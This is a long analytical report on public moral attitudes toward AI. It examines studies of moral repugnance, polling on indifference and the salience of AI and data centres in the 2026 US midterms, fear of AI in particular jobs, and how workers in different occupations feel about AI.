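If the moral judgements of AI's opponents begin with intuition, those of its supporters probably do too. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to withhold a medical AI that saves lives is also expressing a moral conviction, and may have felt it before finding reasons for it. The theory that moral judgement begins with intuition applies to people in general, so it is no special reason to discount the views of AI's opponents.

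Moral attitudes to technology can also respond to argument. In three experiments with several thousand American adults, both moral and practical messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms persuaded people. The moral messages led people to base their attitudes more on morality and made them less willing to compromise, while the practical ones led people to base their attitudes less on morality. Because all the messages argued against technology, the experiments don't show that practical arguments in favour of AI would win over people who think it is wrong. But they do suggest that practical arguments can undo moralization.

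#### The researchers' replies

Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht have answered some of these objections, mostly by discussing whether moral objections are wise rather than where they come from. In an August essay, Oldemburgo de Mello grants that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable and criticises Inzlicht's position. Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible and let evidence change their minds when they do. He accepts that some fixed rules are necessary but warns that rules can go badly wrong, citing societies in which most people have condemned homosexuality. That is a good reason to examine a rule before following it, but it doesn't show that people who follow a rule haven't examined it.

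Oldemburgo de Mello's June essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), argues that keeping these critics in the discussion may be harder than getting AI's champions to build responsibly. When one reader objected that the studies had not compared the two, she agreed that the essay was more speculative than an academic paper. She also told readers that she does not want critics to give up their moral objections. Her more practical concern is that companies and politicians can easily dismiss critics who get facts wrong, because AI companies have money and lobbyists and the critics have little power.

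### How large an improvement would be enough?

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish people who would accept a use of AI only if it brought a very large improvement from people who would refuse it whatever the improvement. Asking whether any benefit would change someone's mind can't separate the two groups. *Moral repugnance* is the belief that a use of AI is inherently wrong, however well it performs. Other researchers have measured it across 940 occupations. Chan and Kurtis registered their plan in May 2026 and intended to survey about 1,500 American adults later that month. They don't appear to have published any results.

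The plan randomly assigns people to one of four groups. Two groups consider autonomous weapons and two consider AI judges. Within each pair, one group reads about AI that acts alone and the other about AI whose decisions a human must authorise or can override. Everyone first chooses between the present human system and an AI system with equally good results. They then consider improvements in performance, equal treatment (or the protection of civilians, for weapons) and cost, each separately. The improvements are 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, followed by 40%, 50%, 75% and 100% for people who still refuse the AI system.

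Suppose Ana and Ben are both in the group asked about AI judges acting alone. Ana rejects them for a 40% improvement in public safety but accepts them for 50%, so 50% is her *switching point*. Ben turns down every offer, including courts that cost far less and treat people far more equally, so he is a *never-switcher*. In an ordinary survey, both might have said that no benefit would change their minds.

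Comparing the groups should help identify what people object to. If never-switchers are common when AI judges act alone but rare when a human can overrule them, people mainly object to having no human who can overrule the AI. If people refuse AI judges that save money but accept ones that treat defendants more equally, their opposition depends on the kind of benefit. Chan and Kurtis also plan to ask how much of one benefit people would trade for another, such as equal treatment for safer streets.

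These choices are still hypothetical, and people may not believe that a court could be twice as good. Some people also won't see the offers as improvements. A pacifist, for example, might not see greater military success as a benefit, and would refuse every offer of it for reasons unrelated to AI.

Chan and Kurtis plan to average eight questions into a "Moral Repugnance Index". Some are about dignity and moral agency, but others are about cyberattacks and the risk that a conflict will escalate. Someone who is only afraid that hackers will take over a weapon could therefore score fairly high on repugnance. The researchers will also analyse each question separately, which should show whether this has happened.

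The experiment ends with a test involving real money. Chan and Kurtis have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can let a computer decide what happens to the donation, or decide for themselves whether to cancel it, halve it, leave it alone, increase it by half or double it. They earn a bonus of 75 cents for leaving it alone, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for cancelling or doubling it.

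Giving up a bonus to change the donation is meant to show that a participant cares about the cause. But only one participant, drawn at random, will receive a bonus and determine the donation. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation costs each person an average of $0.75 ÷ 1,500, or a twentieth of a cent, so the choice is not much more costly than ticking a box. The researchers' promise to send a summary of the results to policymakers, including governors and members of Congress, may give people a better reason to answer seriously.

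## Indifference, neutrality and lack of attention

Most Americans don't oppose AI outright, and perhaps more of them are indifferent to it than afraid or disgusted. This is hard to check with polls, because respondents can seem indifferent for at least five different reasons.

| Condition | What the person might say | Likely response to "AI makes me uneasy" | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
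| Never having heard of AI | "What's that?" | "Don't know" or, if that isn't offered, "neither agree nor disagree" | Asking how much they have heard about it |
| Having no opinion | "I've never thought about it" | The same | Offering "don't know", or asking again later to see if the answer changes |
| Having balanced feelings | "I love it and it worries me" | "Neither agree nor disagree" | Asking about each feeling separately |
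| Caring little | "It makes no difference to me" | "Neither", or a mild answer either way | Asking how much it matters to them |
| Accepting AI without enthusiasm | "It's handy, like a dishwasher" | "Somewhat disagree" | Asking whether they would want to do without it |

The middle answer on a survey scale can combine people who care little about AI, people with mixed feelings and people who have not heard of it, because the scale gives most of them no other suitable option. Only those who care little are indifferent in the strict sense. If fewer people choose the middle answer from one year to the next, some may have heard of AI for the first time, or some with mixed feelings may have made up their minds.

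### How many people have heard of AI

In most countries where pollsters have asked, fairly few adults have heard nothing about AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 14% of adults had heard or read nothing about AI, 47% a little and 34% a lot. Men, young adults and people with more education were the most likely to have heard a lot.

A median is the figure for the middle country, so India counts no more than Greece. India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Because India's population is so large, the share of people across all the surveyed countries who had heard nothing was probably well above the 14% median.

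The share of people who had heard a lot about AI ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan, and IT-Online reports that it tended to be higher in wealthier countries. Concern about AI is also more common in those countries. Some people in poorer countries may therefore seem calm because they haven't heard enough about AI to worry about it.

### What a neutral answer means

Before ChatGPT, about a third of people gave neutral answers to a range of questions about AI. Ipsos' *Widespread concern about artificial intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 20,107 adults in 27 countries, in which 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that they were worried about AI. The neutral share was 36% for stricter limits on governments' use of AI and 33% for banning AI altogether. Many of these people probably had no opinion. A ban is much more drastic than a limit, so the neutral share might have varied more if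 they had been weighing each proposal.

Those figures are now old, and in a newer American survey the share of neutral answers varies much more with the question. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) is a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025. On whether AI would make it too difficult to say what is human, 17% were neutral, but 37% were neutral on whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong.

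Answers to the Wisconsin survey's questions about facts and personal experience help show what people mean by "neither agree nor disagree". About 25% chose it for the statement that they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. This was probably not because they had mixed feelings, since the statement was about whether something had happened. They may have been unsure, never used AI, or clicked through the survey without much thought. Similarly, 36% neither agreed nor disagreed with the false statement that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. The scale had no "don't know" option, and many people seem to have used the middle answer instead. They probably did the same on some of the opinion questions.

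### Mixed, unmoved or merely accepting

In the Wisconsin survey, 49.5% of people expected AI to be "somewhat beneficial" for society, which Eom and colleagues interpret as ambivalence. This was the middle answer of five, but by itself it expresses mild approval, and someone who chose it may see no drawbacks.

Combining the questions on risk and benefit gives better evidence of mixed views. 85.6% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75.0% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60.6% thought both (85.6 + 75.0 − 100). Most of these mixed views were mild. Only 25.5% chose one of the top two answers for benefit, so at most 25.5% saw both a large risk and a large benefit. Both questions also measured judgements about AI rather than feelings.

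In the same survey, 41.5% of respondents expected little or no risk from AI for themselves and 31.5% expected little or no benefit, so at most 31.5% thought AI would hardly affect them either way.

Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that 63% of American voters in a July poll were concerned about AI, 14% were excited and 22% were neither. Because the poll offered "neither" as an answer, that 22% is a better estimate of how many Americans feel little about AI than the 37% in Pew's "equally concerned and excited" group. It may be somewhat too high, because the poll had no option for voters who felt both equally, and some of them may have chosen "neither".

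Acceptance without enthusiasm seems more common than indifference. In the Wisconsin survey, 61.2% at least somewhat agreed that they supported research involving AI, but only 10.4% strongly agreed. Since 25.5% expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial for society, at least 35.7% supported the research without expecting that much benefit. Some of them may have been thinking of research to make AI safer, which a worried person could also support.

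### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Pollsters usually measure salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, with an open question that doesn't mention AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *Most Important Problem* tracks the answers but has no separate category for AI. The nearest is the advancement of computers and technology. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to discuss.

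Other pollsters asked about AI or data centres by name around the midterm elections of November 2026. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an NBC News poll from October. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives results from AP-NORC and Gallup. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls.

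| What the question measured | Date in 2026 | Share for AI or data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country, in people's own words | April to September | 1% or less each month | Gallup |
| The one issue voters most want candidates to discuss, in their own words | July | Under 4% | Pew Research Center |
| Most important issue facing the country | October | 3% | NBC News, in Reason |
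| What drove people's vote | November | 1% | Cygnal, in Mills |
| Data-centre construction "extremely important" to people's vote | October | 30% | Gallup, in EconoTimes |
| AI among the most important issues in people's vote | October | 35% | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes |
| Data centres a major factor in people's vote | November | Over half | CBS News |

The first four questions ask people to choose a single top issue, while the last three let them call several issues important. That difference explains most of the gap between 1% and over half. If 100 voters all worried about prices, health care and AI, in that order, all 100 would tell a pollster that AI concerns them, but none would name it as the most important problem.

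In the AP-NORC poll, 85% of respondents put the economy among their most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of the five. AI mattered to about a third of people at a time when most were concerned about a war and high prices.

Economic issues lead in most surveys that ask people to name the top issue facing their country. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 midterm voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy. Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries in 2025, and according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), the economy came first worldwide but politics did in the United States.

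Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes either. In the spring, only 6% included AI or data centres among the three issues they predicted would matter most to voters (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### Whether data centres or jobs raised it

Data centres made AI a local issue during 2026. Emerson College Polling found that opposition to them rose from 42% of voters in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, while support fell from 33% to 27%. The share who neither supported nor opposed them therefore fell from about 25% to 10%. Opposition rose by 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees but by only 9 among those with a high-school education, perhaps because the more educated group followed the news more closely.

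In November, 41 local ballot measures concerned data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centres and other developments.

Those victories are compatible with Cygnal's 1%. Voters decide a ballot measure on a single issue, so someone who ranks data centres fifteenth among the country's problems can still vote against one, whereas in choosing a member of Congress they must weigh that issue against the fourteen they rank higher. The measures also came from places where people already cared enough to put the issue on a ballot, so the results can't show how strongly the rest of the country felt.

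Journalists disagree about how much data centres affected the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to them helped shape key races. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) points to Democrats who took a hard line on them and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Reason also thinks the issue mattered, but notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set anyone apart. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to raise the issue.

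Some answers about the economy may also reflect worry about AI. Reason argues that anger about data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity prices, adds to general anger about the cost of living. That is plausible, but the NBC poll can't show it, because voters who name the cost of living may be thinking of rent or groceries.

Fear for jobs could be hidden in the same way, since a person who expects to lose work to AI might answer "jobs". The evidence that this fear made AI a higher priority in 2026 is mostly anecdotal. At the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, described young union members in Michigan who were anxious about the careers they were starting. But he also said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, and felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Someone with that complaint might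 blame politicians or prices without mentioning AI.

### Are most people indifferent?

The best argument that most people are indifferent to AI starts with how few Americans name it as the country's main problem unprompted, even after years of heavy news coverage. When pollsters do mention AI, many people give neutral or mild answers, and those who say they are "somewhat concerned" may not have thought about it since the last survey. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be that risky for themselves. If this argument is right, most people have an opinion about AI when asked but feel little about it on an ordinary day.

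Evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that the public is indifferent to AI, at least in the United States. When an Emerson poll let voters say they were neither concerned nor excited, only 22% did. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a Gallup report (Jones, 2026), found that seven in ten people opposed having an AI data centre built locally, including 48% who strongly opposed it. People who didn't care would have little reason to say they were strongly opposed.

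Local opposition to data centres only partly reflects feelings about AI, because people also object to warehouses and motorways near their homes. Complaints about electricity bills and water use would apply to any building with the same needs. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll which found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year. Still, some of the hostility went beyond bills. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When they learned that data centres help to run services such as Netflix and GPS navigation, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

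That reply is closer to acceptance without enthusiasm than to indifference. These voters were content with the technology they had, and many people may feel the same about AI as long as it stays as it is. A company or government would be wrong to assume such people have no view, because Emerson's figures suggest they can quickly take a side when someone proposes to build something nearby.

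## Which jobs the public fears or refuses to give to AI

People who are relaxed about AI in general may still object to its use in a courtroom or at a funeral. Two large surveys covered attitudes toward AI in particular jobs. One measured fear in 20 countries, and the other measured how far Americans would let AI replace workers and whether they thought it morally wrong. Respondents reacted badly to AI judges in both. AI clergy caused relatively little fear in the first survey but drew some of the strongest moral objections in the second.

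### Fear of AI in six jobs

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country. Each national sample matched the population in age and gender. The survey asked about AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist, jobs chosen because the prospect of AI in them was already controversial.

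Their theory is that people hold AI to the standards they would set for a human in the same job, and become afraid when they expect it to fall short. For each job, such as doctor or judge, participants first rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". Finally, they rated on the same scale how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

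For each person and job, the researchers counted the matches, meaning the traits on which AI's potential was at least as high as the job required. The table gives the ratings of an invented respondent, Elena.

| Trait | AI's potential | Needed in a judge | Match? | Needed in a journalist | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20 | 50 | No | 40 | No |
| Sincere | 40 | 90 | No | 85 | No |
| Tolerant | 60 | 80 | No | 60 | Yes |
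| Fair | 55 | 100 | No | 80 | No |
| Competent | 85 | 95 | No | 80 | Yes |
| Determined | 70 | 75 | No | 85 | No |
| Intelligent | 90 | 90 | Yes | 80 | Yes |
| Imaginative | 50 | 30 | Yes | 50 | Yes |
| **Matches** | | | **2** | | **4** |

Across the survey, each extra match was associated with about one point less fear, so the model predicts that Elena will be about two points more afraid of an AI judge than of an AI journalist. The model counts whether AI falls short on a trait, but not by how much. Elena thinks AI would fall 45 points short of the fairness a judge needs and only 5 points short of the determination, but each counts as one missing match.

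Of the six jobs in the survey, people feared AI judges most or second-most in all 20 countries and AI journalists least or second-least in 17. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that people fear AI judges more because defendants have little choice about a verdict, while readers can decide what to make of a news story. The survey didn't test that explanation.

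Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. This pattern differs from Gallup's "Worried West", perhaps because Gallup asked about AI in general. Dong and colleagues compared fear with 11 characteristics of countries, including national income, religiosity and the rule of law, and found no significant correlation for any of the jobs. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

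The survey may also have exaggerated fear because it asked about no other feeling. A participant who found an AI priest absurd or offensive could express that only by reporting fear. Researchers on GM food had the same problem when they offered people only "disgusted" and "angry".

### Why the model explains 0.4% or 40%

The number of a job's eight requirements that people thought AI could meet accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in individual fear ratings. On average, someone who thought AI could meet all eight would be eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could meet none. People also differ in how anxious they are, whom they trust and how readily they give high ratings, but the model does not include these differences.

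Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis after averaging matches and fear over the 500 people in each country, which gave 120 pairs of averages, one for each job in each country. Matches accounted for 40% of the variation in these averages. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals. Suppose individual fear ratings have a variance of 1,000 and matches account for 4 of it, or 0.4%. If averaging cut the variance to 10 and left those 4 intact, matches would account for 40%, although their effect on fear had not grown.

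The differences between country averages are mostly real rather than sampling noise. To check this, the researchers built 20 imaginary countries, each with 500 ratings per job drawn at random from the whole survey. For every job, the variance in average fear of AI was at most 4.2 across the imaginary countries and at least 13.2 across the real ones.

The 40% therefore applies to populations. A health ministry could use the model to roughly guess whether AI doctors will cause more fear in its country than AI managers will, but not to predict which patients will be afraid. It also couldn't expect to calm a frightened patient much by arguing that AI can be sincere.

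Even for populations, 40% is a high estimate. It falls to about 15% once the analysis accounts for each job's typical level of fear. With only six jobs, other differences between them, such as a judge's power to send somebody to prison, can look like an effect of mismatched traits. The model also underestimates fear of AI judges, which suggests that something outside the eight traits affects that fear. In China, Japan and Turkey, more matches did not go with less fear. Dong and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from those exceptions, since a few are likely by chance among 20 countries.

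The qualities people thought a job required accounted on their own for 28.5% of the variation in average fear, while AI's perceived potential accounted for almost none. This is partly because participants rated AI's potential once rather than separately for each job, so those ratings can't explain why the same person fears an AI judge more than an AI journalist. They could have explained why some people or countries are more afraid than others, but they didn't. Convincing the public that AI could one day be intelligent, warm and fair may therefore do little to reduce fear. Evidence that AI is safe could reduce it more, because people can think a machine is highly capable and also think it is dangerous.

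### Which jobs Americans would hand over

"Performance or Principle", an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, examines which objections to AI in a job would disappear if the technology improved. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each rated ten occupations chosen at random, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

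*Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes a study in which participants read an occupation's official title and description. They then said whether AI, given its current capabilities, should help workers with the core tasks (augmentation) or do those tasks in their place (automation). They answered again while imagining AI that outperformed humans at the job "at a much lower cost".

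Automation had majority support in 30.0% of occupations with present-day AI and in 58.3% when participants imagined better and cheaper AI. Augmentation was far more popular. According to Harvard Business School's article *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), 94% favoured it with present-day AI and nearly 96% with the advanced version.

Friis and Riley conclude that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability", as quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The figures support a weaker claim. Automation lacked majority support in 70% of occupations at first, and in 42% when people were asked to imagine a better and much cheaper AI, so about three-fifths of the occupations that initially lacked a majority still had none. Support probably rose in many of those too without reaching half. Because the imaginary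 AI was cheaper as well as more capable, the figures don't show how much of the change was due to capability alone.

With 25 raters per occupation, the share who support automating a job has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If 55% of Americans supported automating bakers' work, a random sample of 25 would fail to show a majority about three times in ten. Such errors happen in both directions and partly cancel out in the totals, so the 58% figure is more reliable than the result for any one job.

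Friis and Riley classed about 12% of the 940 occupations as off limits because of their high scores for moral repugnance. These include clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Since 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, at least about 30% lacked it even though people didn't find AI clearly repugnant in those jobs. Nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers seem to belong to this group. Participants may have doubted that AI could really outperform a reactor operator, or may have wanted bakers to keep their jobs. Neither reason fits well under "performance" or "principle".

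Friis and Riley also compared people's acceptance of AI in each job with AI's ability to do it. In "moral friction zones", AI is capable but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent zones", people would accept automation that AI can't yet provide, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. A company that looked only at technical ability would expect to automate the first kind of job without trouble and the second not at all.

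The jobs that the public wants to keep from AI tend to pay more, and their workers are disproportionately white and female. Public resistance could therefore protect some women's jobs while leaving lower-paid workers more exposed, according to the abstract in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

All of these answers are hypothetical. Participants weren't asked about their own occupations, and Riley says people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". Repeating the first question, which asked about automation "given current capabilities", would better test whether people respond to real improvement as they say they would to imagined improvement. AI has improved a good deal since 2025, so if most objections depend on performance, more than 30% of occupations should now have majority support for automation.

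### How the repugnance scale works

Economists and sociologists use "repugnance" for the reaction that makes some trades taboo even though people would pay for them, such as organ sales. Friis and Riley adapted the idea into seven statements about AI in a given job. One is "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another is that the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. Each person's score for an occupation is the average of their seven answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the occupation's score is the average across everyone who rated it.

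| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Friis and Riley account for uncertainty when they classify occupations, because with only about 25 scores per occupation, an average could fall above or below the midpoint of 4 by chance. They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new sets of scores of the same size from the original ones, allowing repeats, and averaging each set. The middle 95% of those averages form a confidence interval. Automating an occupation counts as "morally repugnant" if the whole interval is above 4, "morally permissible"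 if the whole interval is below 4, and "morally ambivalent" if the interval includes 4.

Suppose an occupation's average score is 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8 among raters. With 25 raters, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.8 to 5.2, and the occupation is classed as ambivalent. With 100 raters and the same average and standard deviation, the interval narrows to about 4.1 to 4.9, and the occupation is classed as repugnant. The 12% figure therefore depends on the number of raters, and more occupations would probably have been classed as repugnant in a larger survey.

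Raters can also disagree widely about an occupation labeled "off limits." If 60% of raters averaged 6.5 and the other 40% averaged 2.5, the occupation would score 4.9 and count as repugnant, even though the second group saw little wrong with automating it.

The scale also partly overlaps with the question about advanced AI. Anyone who agrees that a job should stay off limits "no matter how advanced AI becomes" has almost said that they would reject automation by more advanced AI. This overlap is part of the reason people still oppose automating repugnant occupations even when AI improves.

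### Disgust, principle or betrayal?

A high repugnance score is not necessarily evidence of disgust, though people sometimes treat it that way. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the scale as covering dignity, betrayal and categorical prohibitions, none of which requires revulsion. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a Poznań University of Economics and Business commentary on the study, nevertheless describes the 12% of occupations as evoking "moral disgust".

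The statement about jobs staying off limits measures principled objection. Agreeing with it is a form of consequence insensitivity, which researchers often take as a sign of moral conviction. Among the four invented patients who turned down an AI therapist, Priya would agree with the statement because she thinks it is wrong to hand people in distress over to software. Tom feels revulsion but would disagree with the statement, since he is glad that AI helps others. A scale made of such statements would identify Priya but could miss Tom, the only one of the four who is disgusted.

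Betrayal is different because it depends on trust and often on deception. A patient who finds out that their therapist was software has a grievance even if the therapy worked. Marta, who worried only about safety, would probably feel betrayed too. Telling patients in advance would remove this objection, but it wouldn't satisfy Priya.

These objections may not occur together. In Eriksson and colleagues' study of 100 uses of AI, how dishonest people thought a use was had little relation to how unnatural they thought it was (a correlation of 0.10). If betrayal and a sense of wrongness are also largely separate in judgements about jobs, two occupations could get the same repugnance score for different reasons. Publishing the answers to each of the seven statements for each occupation would show whether that happens.

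Athletes are a good example of how broad the scale is. Spectators go to a race to see what people can do, so a robot would defeat the purpose of the race, and the same may be true of some art. Making robots faster won't remove this objection, but calling it moral seems an exaggeration. A robot that runs faster than any human is neither disgusting nor dishonest, and few people would think it sinful to build one.

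Questions about whole occupations may also be too broad to capture people's moral views. Downes and colleagues argue for asking about tasks instead, though they concede that this is harder on a large scale. Someone who wants clergy to stay human may be thinking of deathbed visits and not object to software doing the parish accounts. The near-universal support for augmentation suggests that many people already make this distinction.

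### Clergy, carers and judges

If repugnance were just intense fear, the same jobs should stand out in both surveys. The closest comparisons are below, though the occupations don't match exactly.

| Job in the fear survey | Fear in 20 countries | Nearest occupation in the American survey | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Highest or second-highest in every country | Administrative law judges | Repugnance 5.62 |
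| Doctor | Strong in some countries | Sports medicine physicians | No majority for automation, even by better AI |
| Care worker | Strong in some countries | Childcare workers | Repugnance 5.86 |
| Religious worker | Low, about the same as for journalists | Clergy | Repugnance 5.91 |

Clergy are the clearest exception. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between fear of AI religious workers and fear of AI journalists, whereas the other jobs all differed from one another. People presumably think an AI priest is unlikely to hurt anyone, and they can leave if they dislike its sermon. But some worshippers still object, because they consider a preacher who believes nothing a fraud, however good the sermon. Dong and colleagues mention earlier research in Japan and Singapore in which people doubted that an AI preacher's faith was credible.

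Part of the contrast could come from comparing different populations. The United States is one of the more fearful countries in Dong and colleagues' survey, and Americans may fear AI clergy more than the 20-country average suggests. Asking the same people how much they fear AI in each job and how repugnant they find it would settle this.

Across the 100 uses of AI in Eriksson and colleagues' study, the correlation between how risky and how unnatural Americans found a use was 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Perceived risk and unnaturalness are only approximate measures of fear and repugnance, but the weak correlation makes it more plausible that people would find AI clergy wrong without finding them frightening.

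Care work seems to attract both fear and refusal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development attributes the strong fear of AI doctors and care workers in some countries to a belief that AI lacks empathy. People may fear that a carer who doesn't notice distress will leave someone in pain, or they may object to being cared for by a machine at all. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 47% of Americans expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to make them better. People were still open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis as long as a human reviewed its work, so they seem to object more to AI replacing doctors than to its use alongside them.

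*People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports growing support for robots in workplaces but continued low trust in them for jobs that involve empathy and care. Getting used to robots in places like warehouses may not make people much more willing to have them care for patients.

Judges rank high on both lists, but the objection to AI judges may be easier to change than their repugnance score suggests. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI* describes an experiment by Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson in which 9,000 people chose between a human and an algorithm to approve loans or decide whether to release defendants before trial. After Bansak and Paulson adjusted for performance, people still preferred the human by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 for pretrial release.

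That preference depended heavily on who people thought was better at the task. For decisions about release, 63% of those who believed humans did better chose the human, while 56% of those who believed algorithms did better chose the algorithm. People seem to be concerned about performance, although their beliefs may partly come from a dislike of using algorithms in court.

Even so, 44% of the people who thought algorithms were better at these tasks still wanted a human to decide on release. Some may have doubted the particular algorithm's quality, while others may have wanted someone who could answer for the decision. Eriksson and colleagues found that a perceived loss of accountability made people less accepting of AI in organisations, including courts. Dong and colleagues' eight traits describe a judge's character but not whether anyone can hold the judge to account, which may be one reason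 their model underestimates the fear of AI judges.

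## How workers in different occupations feel about AI

Workers differ widely in how they feel about AI in their own occupations. They have more at stake than the Americans surveyed about which occupations should not use AI, most of whom were judging jobs they had never done. Most game artists think generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is hurting their industry. Most of the scientists in a 2025 study wanted more help from AI than it could give them.

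The table below draws on professional surveys and one large set of interviews. GDC (2026), which organises the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the games industry. Stack Overflow, a programming site, surveyed software developers about job security for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) and about happiness at work for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude AI models, interviewed 1,250 people about AI in their work. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) includes a small survey about AI in creative work.

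| Who | Date and sample | What they said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game artists | 2026, part of a sample of over 2,300 | Generative AI is having a negative impact on the game industry | 64% | GDC |
| Game designers and writers | Same survey | Same statement | 63% | GDC |
| Game programmers | Same survey | Same statement | 59% | GDC |
| Software developers | 2025 | AI is not a threat to their job | 64% | Stack Overflow |
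| Software developers | 2026, 18,876 answers | Not happy at work | 33% | Stack Overflow |
| People in creative work | 2026, 50 people | Negative or sceptical about AI's role in the future of creative work | 8% | *The Human Creativity Benchmark* |
| Creative professionals | 2025, 125 people | Try to manage how their peers judge their use of AI | 70% | Anthropic |
| Scientists | 2025, 125 people | Doubts about trust and reliability are the main barrier to using AI | 79% | Anthropic |
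| General workforce | 2025, 1,000 people | Anxious about AI's impact on their future | 55% | Anthropic |

The table can't rank occupations by how much they dislike AI because the surveys asked such different questions. The samples also differ, since 49 of the 50 respondents in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* already used AI in their creative work, compared with 36% of the games professionals in GDC's survey. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 8% and 64%.

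### Game developers and programmers

Opinion of generative AI in the games industry has worsened quickly. The share of professionals who thought it was having a negative impact rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. GDC broadened the 2026 survey to represent more of the industry, including marketers and investors, but that is unlikely to explain the rise. Executives and people in business roles were more likely to see a positive impact (19%, against 7% overall), so adding more of them should have made the results more positive.

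Layoffs may have worsened attitudes toward AI. In the same survey, 28% of respondents had been laid off in the past two years. A recently laid-off artist may resent a studio's spending on AI even if AI had nothing to do with the layoff.

Some comments express more than one feeling. Wccftech's *AI is theft, I have to use it, otherwise I'll get fired* takes its title from a Ukrainian developer's answer. Calling AI theft sounds angry, but the developer fears the employer rather than the technology. A survey that only counted users would record this developer as an AI adopter. Another respondent, quoted by TechSpot, would rather "quit the industry than use generative AI". That could be disgust or principle, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which.

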